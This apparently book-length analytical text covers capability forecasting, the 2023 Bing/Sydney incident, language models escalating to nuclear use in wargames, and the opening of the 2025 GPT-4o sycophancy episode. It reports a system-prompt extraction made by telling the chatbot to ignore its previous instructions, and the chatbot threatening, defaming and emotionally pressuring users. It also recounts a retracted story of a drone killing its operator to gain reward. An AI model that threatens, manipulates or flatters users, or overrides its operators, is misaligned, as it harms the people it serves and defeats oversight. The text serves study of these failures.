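Researchers have since tried to use these findings to forecast models' abilities, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores followed a predictable trend on only 18, or 39%. On the others, as the loss fell, scores got worse, went up and down, rose suddenly or showed no clear trend. Trends could also depend on experimental details. Scores on one test of common sense were irregular in one study but followed a neat curve in another that offered a different number of answer options.

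Small experiments are better at forecasting loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues obtained a good scaling law from models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after trying about 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With four combinations, no law was visible. To predict abilities from loss, they rely on earlier findings that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss. Developers can use this to compare designs, but not to predict what a model will do at a loss that no model has yet reached.

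Watching the mechanism behind a skill form may give earlier warning that the skill will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starts. Each developed an attention head that focuses on the previous token, and later learned to continue repeated sequences. The time at which the head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The warning typically came 975 training steps in advance, about 15% of the run.

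Howe also looked for conditions in which the method would fail. In an artificial language where attention to the previous token was useful even without the skill, the head formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning the skill, so all ten warnings were false. A stricter rule that required several signs at once gave no false alarms. Both rules work only for skills whose mechanisms researchers already understand, and researchers understand very few of these mechanisms in large models.

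### Abilities from reinforcement learning

Forecasts from pretraining loss also leave out reinforcement learning, which produces much of the reasoning in recent models. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), mid-sized models with this training and carefully chosen data often match or beat far larger ones. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model, without worked examples to imitate. Its developers considered it an open question which abilities would emerge at that size.

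Researchers disagree about whether this training creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They often compare models by giving them many attempts at each problem. If a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100, so training that raises the rate to 90% has made an existing ability more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites several studies in which models given many attempts solved fewer problems after training than before, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions they tried. The paper agrees with other studies that found the opposite. It argues that training improves the individual steps of a solution until the model can complete chains of reasoning that it could not produce before.

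The arithmetic behind the scoring objection also applies here. A solution with 50 steps, each right with probability 0.80, succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that probability to 0.99, the solution succeeds about 60% of the time. Whether this is a new ability or an improved one is partly a matter of definition. A developer trying to forecast the change could measure the individual steps in advance, but would almost never see the base model complete the whole solution.

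There is some evidence of both kinds of change inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on maths problems strengthened many reasoning-related internal features that the base model already had. Another 13 features had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end.

### Skills that nobody measured

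All these forecasting methods require someone to choose a skill to test. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will be able to multiply can score partial answers, train several copies and look for the mechanism. These methods can't predict a skill that nobody has thought of, even if it improves smoothly as models grow. Developers can also know what a model is able to do without knowing how often it will do something rare and harmful.

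Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can give a language model any input, so some of its abilities remain unknown until a user happens to try the right one. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Its makers had trained the model further for the game, but players found inputs that made it discuss any subject they liked, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

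## Bing's chatbot turning hostile in February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released to the public the following month. Within days, testers were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared its love for them. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft strictly limited the length of conversations. The company named two causes. Outsiders have suggested others, but they could not examine the model, so most of the evidence comes from the conversations.

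### From a test in India to the launch

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user called Deepa Gupta complained about it on the company's support forum. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reports that Sydney's replies had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When he warned that he might report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and that he was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them.

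Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 for people who had joined a waiting list. By 9 February, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had obtained its system prompt by asking it to ignore its previous instructions and display the text above the conversation. The extracts in Willison (2023) call the chatbot Sydney and include an instruction to keep that name secret. A second student got the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer, so the chatbot had probably not made it up. Microsoft later confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine.

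Some of the early arguments began with ordinary questions. One user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing nearby, and the chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because it was still 2022. When the user said that his phone showed the year as 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone had a virus, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023).

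Matt O'Brien, a reporter at the Associated Press, asked the chatbot about its past mistakes. It complained about news coverage of them, denied the errors and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. Its replies grew more hostile when he asked it to explain itself. NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, which carries the Associated Press's own account, reports that the chatbot also claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s.

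### The conversation with Kevin Roose

The best-documented case is a two-hour conversation on 14 February with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Roose published the full transcript in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), so readers can check which of his messages came before each change in the chatbot's replies.

Roose began by asking for the chatbot's code name and its rules, and it declined to give them. He asked what it would like to be able to do and what caused it stress. In his fifteenth message he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden, dark wishes. The chatbot answered that it might not have one. Roose then asked it to imagine that it did and to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that this was only an experiment and not its real self, then listed wishes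 to be free, powerful and alive.

Roose asked what destructive acts such a self would enjoy. The chatbot wrote a list, which a safety filter deleted. He asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical, and this time a list stayed on the screen. When he pressed for something more extreme, the filter removed that answer too. The chatbot asked to change the subject, and when Roose urged it "as a friend" to continue, it called him pushy and manipulative. He apologised and asked if they could be friends, and the replies became affectionate again.

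In its 41st reply, the chatbot asked Roose whether he believed, trusted and liked it. He answered that he trusted and liked it. The chatbot offered to tell him a secret, and he asked for one it had never told anyone. In its 44th reply, it said that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him.

From then on, Roose mostly tried to change the subject. He told the chatbot that he was happily married, and it contradicted him. He asked about films and programming languages, and it returned to love in both answers. Of the 18 replies from the declaration onward, 15 end by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave a normal search answer with practical advice. But when he remarked that it seemed to want to talk about something else, it began declaring its love again.

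### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft responded on 15 February with a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, which reported that conversations of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or lead to answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft believed this happened because very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes matched the user's tone. xAI's chatbot Grok also showed this second tendency in 2025.

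Microsoft also admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for general exploration and entertainment. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, said in an interview for WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) that the company had not expected people to spend hours in conversations that became personal. He described the bad cases as a handful among about a million testers.

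On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, where a turn is one question and one reply, and each user to 50 turns a day. The company said in its notice of the change, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If a million testers had each held one conversation, about 10,000 would have been that long. Under the new limit, Roose's conversation would have ended with his request to see the rules, long before he mentioned a shadow self. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and let users choose between a precise, a balanced and a creative tone.

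Conversation length fits Roose's case well, but a long conversation can't be a necessary condition, because the Associated Press found that the chatbot became defensive after only a handful of questions about its mistakes. Mirroring fits the parts of Roose's conversation in which he was warm and confiding. It does not explain why the chatbot contradicted him about his marriage, or why it told a user that his phone had a virus. Microsoft said it believed both were causes, but its post gives no experiment or comparison to support them. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love.

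Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected to describing the problem as one of tone. He told the Associated Press that the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

There is also a dispute about whether Microsoft should have foreseen the behaviour. Gupta's complaint had been on Microsoft's own forum for over two months. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* criticises the company for not disclosing at first that it had run a test in India. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses from the early model. If that is right, Microsoft had reason to expect strange answers, but the warning was too general to show that the chatbot would insult reporters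 or try to break up a marriage.

### How a small change of tone can grow

A chatbot's model does not change during a conversation. At each turn, the software gives it the system prompt and the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies and any search results, and the model writes a continuation. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes Bing this way, as a model that continues one long document.

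This has two effects in a long conversation. One is that the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the input. Suppose the instructions are 1,000 words long and each turn adds 200 words. The instructions are half of the text after five turns, a quarter after 15 and about a tenth after 44. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues, who found that models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suspected that the models paid less attention to the instructions as the conversation grew.

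The other effect is feedback. An affectionate reply makes an affectionate continuation more likely, because the model has learned that documents usually keep their tone. If each reply were 1.1 times as affectionate as the one before, the affection would be 1.6 times its starting level after five replies and about 66 times after 44. With a factor of 0.9, it would fade almost to nothing. Real replies can't become 66 times as affectionate, and no one has measured such a factor for Bing, but the example shows why a model could seem stable in a short test and behave very differently in a long conversation.

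The user also contributes to this loop. Roose's friendly answers encouraged more confiding replies from the chatbot, which gave him more to ask about. Repetition can reinforce itself in the same way, because even small language models learn to continue patterns that have appeared in their input. Once several replies had ended with the same three questions, the next was likely to do so too.

Clearing the conversation removes this accumulated text, which is why a limit on turns could help without retraining. But feedback only amplifies an existing tendency, so it does not explain why Bing's replies so often became hostile or romantic rather than, for instance, dull.

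### Explanations from outside the company

One explanation is that web search gave the chatbot articles about itself. Bing could add news to the conversation, and by mid-February much of the news about Bing described it as unstable. There is good evidence that this happened. beSpacific's *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* quotes a report on users who showed the chatbot articles about its leaked instructions and got angry replies. Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* describes how the chatbot then called the reporter who covered this "the culprit and the enemy". The Associated Press conversation was also about past coverage.

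However, a well-trained assistant could summarise a critical article without responding angrily. Search also played little visible part in Roose's conversation. The chatbot mentioned search results when it defined the shadow self and when it gave advice about rakes, but not in its replies about love. The February coverage can't have caused Gupta's exchange, which took place the previous November. Search results probably set off some of the hostile conversations, but they don't explain the whole pattern well.

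Another suggestion is that Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 whose post-training was incomplete. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) confirms that the chatbot used GPT-4 and that the company had worked with the model for months before its public release. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to decline provocative questions, was much less likely to insult people. Narayanan concluded that Microsoft had removed OpenAI's safeguards.

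The rest is conjecture. Different post-training could produce such a difference between two chatbots, but so could different system prompts or Bing's use of web search. Press accounts conflict on whether the version Microsoft received had been through reinforcement learning from human ratings. Outsiders would need the training records to settle the question.

The test in India could help identify the cause, but accounts of it also conflict. Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney in India used "earlier models". Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from a joint safety board. If Gupta was talking to GPT-4, his complaint is consistent with an unfinished version of that model being at fault. If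 he was talking to an older model, similar behaviour appeared without GPT-4, so the cause is more likely to be something the two systems shared, such as Microsoft's own instructions or training.

The third explanation is that the model was role-playing, continuing the story that the conversation suggested. This applies the broader theory that language models play characters. Roose speculated that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his questions about dark fantasies had made unhinged answers more likely.

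Roose's transcript supports the second guess quite well. The dark wishes appeared only after he had asked for them. The chatbot also often reused his words. For example, when he apologised for being too forward because it was his first time chatting like this, it apologised for being too sensitive because it was its own first time. When he asked for the names of the people who built it, it made up three colleagues, Alice, Bob and Carol. The secret also had a source in the text. The system prompt contained a name that the chatbot was supposed to hide, and Roose had mentioned that name in his third message, which gave the chatbot useful material for a confession scene.

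Role-play is a weaker explanation for the declaration of love. Roose had asked for a secret and offered friendship, but not romance, and he spent most of the next hour resisting it. By then, though, the document contained many pages of emotional confession, and a lover who won't accept rejection is a familiar character in fiction. Role-play fits the argument about *Avatar* less well. The model's training data probably ended before 2023, so an outdated belief about the year is a simpler explanation for how that dispute began, though not for the chatbot's rudeness.

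A proper test would involve rerunning the same conversation many times on the same model, changing one message at a time. Microsoft could have done this, but outsiders could use only the public service, which the company was updating daily.

### Measuring drift inside later models

Researchers call a model's gradual departure from its intended character "persona drift". *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three models whose public weights allow this kind of experiment: Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. None of them existed when Microsoft launched its chatbot, so the results can show that a mechanism is real in language models but can't prove that it operated in Bing.

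The method depends on activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. The activations at one layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a trait of the model's character may correspond to a direction in that space. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used such directions, which they called persona vectors, to monitor and adjust traits such as sycophancy. Lu and colleagues later looked for a single direction that would show how close a model was to its usual assistant character.

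They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role. A second model discarded the answers that did not fit the role. For every role, the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

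*v* = (average for the normal assistant) − (average over all fully played roles)

A reply's position on the axis shows how assistant-like the model's activations are as it writes. The researchers had separately found the direction along which the roles differed most, and the axis closely matches it. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end of that direction, and characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The pattern was nearly the same in all three models.

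To test whether the axis influences a model's character or only correlates with it, Lu and colleagues pushed the activations along it as the models wrote. Pushing away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name and past, and pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

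The researchers then ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. Individual messages that caused drift included emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its experiences, and complaints that it was hiding behind its training. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept it near the assistant end.

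Much of Roose's conversation resembles the messages that caused drift, since he kept asking the chatbot about its feelings, its rules and its hidden self. His request for help with a rake was the kind of practical task that returns a model to its normal behaviour, and it worked for one reply. His question about programming languages should have worked too, but the chatbot still talked about love in its answer.

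Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the most recent message, which complicates the idea that a model's own replies carry it steadily away from its usual character. In their models, much of the feedback seems to come through the user, who responds to what the model has just written. Bing's long run of declarations against Roose's wishes looks more persistent than this, so it may not have worked the same way.

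Models that had moved away from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

To hold a model steady, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping, which changes the activations *h* at a layer as follows:

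*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position on the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and brings the position up to 5. The researchers set *τ* near the typical position of a normal assistant reply and applied the cap at several layers at once.

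Capping reduced harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues also replayed a few conversations that had gone badly. In one, Qwen had promised a lonely user that it would be with them forever and encouraged them to withdraw from other people. Given the same user messages with the cap on, it offered support and suggested contact with others. The replays are persuasive about those conversations, but there were only a few, and the users in the measured conversations were simulated.

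The three models were also much less capable than the best ones at the time. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations and found drift in long coding sessions, the kind of work that had kept Lu and colleagues' models fairly stable. Its sessions were far longer, up to 1,500 steps in one experiment. Some models drifted almost immediately, while one hardly drifted. The test mostly gave models transcripts that other models had produced, so it does not show how far each would drift in its own session.

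*ContextEcho* also compared remedies. Inserting one short exchange of about 78 tokens made all 23 models sound more like their usual assistant selves. Compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary to save space, did not reliably have this effect. Microsoft's limit in 2023 was more drastic than either remedy because it deleted the conversation without keeping a summary.

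## Language models recommending escalation in simulated wars

In May 2023, a US Air Force colonel told a London conference about a simulation, which had never taken place, in which a drone attacked its own operator. Researchers have since run real experiments in which language models play national leaders in a crisis, or their advisers. Many of the models chose threats or attacks, sometimes nuclear ones, but how often they did so varied greatly with the instructions and the rules of the game.

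### The drone story

The colonel, Tucker Hamilton, was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. PC Gamer reported that, in his account, an AI-controlled drone had to destroy missile sites, but a human had final approval of each attack. In remarks quoted by Gizmodo Australia, he said the drone killed the operator who was preventing its attacks. After learning that it would lose points for this, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

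The story spread widely, perhaps because it illustrates reward hacking so clearly. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes Hamilton as saying "We've never run that experiment". An Air Force spokesperson also denied the story to The War Zone. Jalopnik, which had repeated the story, corrected it in *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

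The many news reports were all based on one summary of a talk, with no published experiment behind it. Readers can check similar reports by looking for the original record, which should show who ran the test, on which model and how many times, and what instructions and options the model had.

### Eight nations and 27 actions

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now obsolete. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. Some nations wanted to expand and others wanted to keep the existing order. Every turn, each copy wrote out its private reasoning, then chose up to three actions from a list of 27 that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. It could also send messages to other nations. The researchers ran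 ten games per model in each of three scenarios: one with no initial conflict, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored level *x* as 2<sup>*x*</sup> − 4:

| De-escalation | Status quo | Posturing | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 60 |

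A nation that took one de-escalating action, one posturing action and one non-violent escalation in a turn would score −2 + 4 + 12 = 14. These are the results for the scenario with no initial conflict:

| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
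| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |

GPT-3.5's low rates amount to about 1.2 nuclear actions per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none in any scenario. The average score can be misleading. GPT-4 scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat without taking any violent actions, because it took roughly three times as many actions and the milder ones added up.

All five models tended to build up their armed forces, even though disarmament was an option. Escalation also came in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. GPT-3.5 justified one nuclear attack as a way to remove a rival's new nuclear threat.

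GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 before post-training, took nuclear actions much more often than the finished model. It once explained a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." The difference suggests that post-training made GPT-4 more restrained, although base models also follow instructions poorly.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three much more capable models against one another: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals.

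On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level choices carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made the action more severe than the model had intended.

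At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of games, and 76% of games included threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The mildest action they took, returning forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of choices.

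The models mostly justified escalation by the need to look credible. Claude, playing a declining power, wrote, "I cannot afford to appear weak when directly challenged by a rising power". Other reasons were that the chance to act was running out, that it was useful to seem unpredictable, and that they had to avoid certain defeat. GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets, while Gemini threatened cities. These explanations may not be the real causes. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

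The 95% figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, and an average game contained about 32 choices. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, which is easy to misread as a share of choices. If each choice independently had a 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, 95% of games would include at least one. Even a 2% chance would produce one in nearly half of games. Choices in a crisis are not independent, but a rare action still has many chances to occur in a long game.

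### Single questions and human players

A newer paper, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tests models on one decision at a time. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. For each crisis, the model recommended no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

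Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8–22% depending on the model. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

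Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested their scenarios on people, so their results can't show whether the models are more warlike than human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions and strategy. Jensen and colleagues note that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but that this game had no nuclear options.

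The models in *Human vs. Machine* were also poor at simulating particular people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. Human players do not always show restraint. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and shocked its participants.

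### Training texts

Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than how they calm down, and that models pick up this bias. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so few of those doubts reach the training data.

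None of these researchers trained otherwise identical models on different texts, which would be a direct test. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, instead changed the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a fictional nuclear power on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or morality. In one version, only a nuclear launch could prevent defeat, and in another, the model's side was certain to win whether or not it launched. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs in which each model launched.

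| Model | Launch needed, English | Launch unnecessary, English | Launch unnecessary, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 79 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

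Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The rules and goals were the same, so the difference probably comes from what the model associates with nuclear weapons in each language. Japanese has many everyday words for the survivors and remains of the atomic bombings, which may strengthen those associations. But none of the nine models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and five of them launched about as often in both languages.

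Jensen and colleagues found another sign of learned associations when they changed only the country in otherwise identical crises. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. They may have been following descriptions of each country's policies in their training data, which could be reasonable. A model can also repeat history. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes Napoleonic wargames run at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game.

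Training texts therefore seem to matter, but they can't be the whole cause, because the same model behaved very differently in different scenarios in Payne's games.

### Instructions to win

League and Dawson also simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, and did so again when one side received new nuclear weapons. The researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its terms, and the game turned nuclear. This is the clearest evidence that players' goals affect whether they escalate, although the researchers ran each version only a few times.

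Rivera and colleagues had tried the opposite change, removing the nations' goals from the prompt. GPT-3.5 then took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, but GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which had taken very few to begin with, did not change significantly. None of the three models' average escalation scores changed significantly.

The wording of a crisis has a similar effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

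Payne's scenarios put far more pressure on the players. In one, he warned a declining power that "Appearing weak will accelerate your decline", and Claude gave a very similar reason for escalating. In another, he wrote that survival required decisive nuclear action. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne thinks post-training had made it cautious until defeat became certain. But the scenarios with deadlines also tended to describe graver threats, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

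### No real cost

Models may escalate because nobody dies in a simulation and they have no city or family to lose. Payne suggests that human restraint rests partly on fear, which the models may lack. If models escalate because they treat the war as unreal, telling them it is a simulation should make them more aggressive. Rivera and colleagues originally told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences. When the researchers instead said that the game was purely a simulation, average escalation did not change significantly, and GPT-3.5 may even have taken fewer severe actions.

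They also warned the model that it would be shut down permanently if another nation hit it with a nuclear weapon. This made no significant difference to average escalation either. These tests used old models and only ten games per version, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Models seem to show more restraint when they think about human costs. In Touchent's English runs where victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The moral language may have influenced the decision, or both may have had the same cause.

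### Rules that reward escalation

Payne's game offered many ways to back down, but all of them put a side at a disadvantage. On each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no compromise could benefit both. The most extreme nuclear threats also counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne hid the numbers behind these rules from the models, but they saw the result of every turn and could learn from it. Restraint was a losing strategy. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in its games without a deadline against other models and lost all of them.

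League and Dawson let players describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list. Since their early games also left the goals open, they can't tell how much this freedom contributed to the peaceful outcomes. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model and scenario, varying only the goals and whether players choose from a list.

In a small test of how a fixed list of options affects answers, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above". Models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation. Of the 40 answers that proposed an alternative across all four subjects in the test, reviewers judged 28 to be close to the model's usual choice. Eight were more restrained or cooperative, and four were more forceful. The fixed list therefore excluded some milder options, but this probably doesn't explain most of the escalation.

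Other simulations have produced less extreme results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes games in which nuclear use usually stayed limited. Most of these games ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. The evidence so far suggests that goals and rules were major causes of the near-universal nuclear use in Payne's games, and that each model's training affects how strongly it responds to them.

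### Games and advice in a real crisis

Panda and Reddie object that games between language models show how those models behave but reveal very little about a nuclear crisis between humans. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let these models make nuclear decisions. A model may also treat a game differently from a request for advice. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game.

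Armed forces are already trying out language models. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 report that the US Department of Defense was testing five of them for military planning in a simulated conflict. Scale AI, which opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions, says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that governments are adopting AI rapidly. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use, but a model could still influence the assessments and options they see. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes an arms control expert who knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on using AI in nuclear command and control.

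Refusals offer limited protection, because a planner may well present a question as an exercise. Models can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one, as some Claude agents did in 2026. A planner who asks only once would not notice that repeating the question could produce a different recommendation.

It is unclear how much such advice would sway a human decision-maker. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames with language models should not inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Until one exists, Matlin would use the wargames only to look for failures in the models.

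## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after it had reached everyone, and then published a much fuller explanation than Microsoft had given for Bing's hostile chatbot. That explanation is the company's own early judgement, and no experiment has confirmed it.

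### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected users to find the change fairly subtle, so it made no special announcement. Over the next two days it monitored how people used the new version and what they reported. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt as a quick, partial fix. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

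OpenAI described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" in a short statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It published a longer account on 2 May. Neither quotes any of the answers, but the longer one lists several kinds, which these invented examples illustrate:

- A user shares an ordinary poem, and the chatbot calls it a work of genius.
- A user suspects, without evidence, that a friend is mocking her. The chatbot tells her that her instincts are right.
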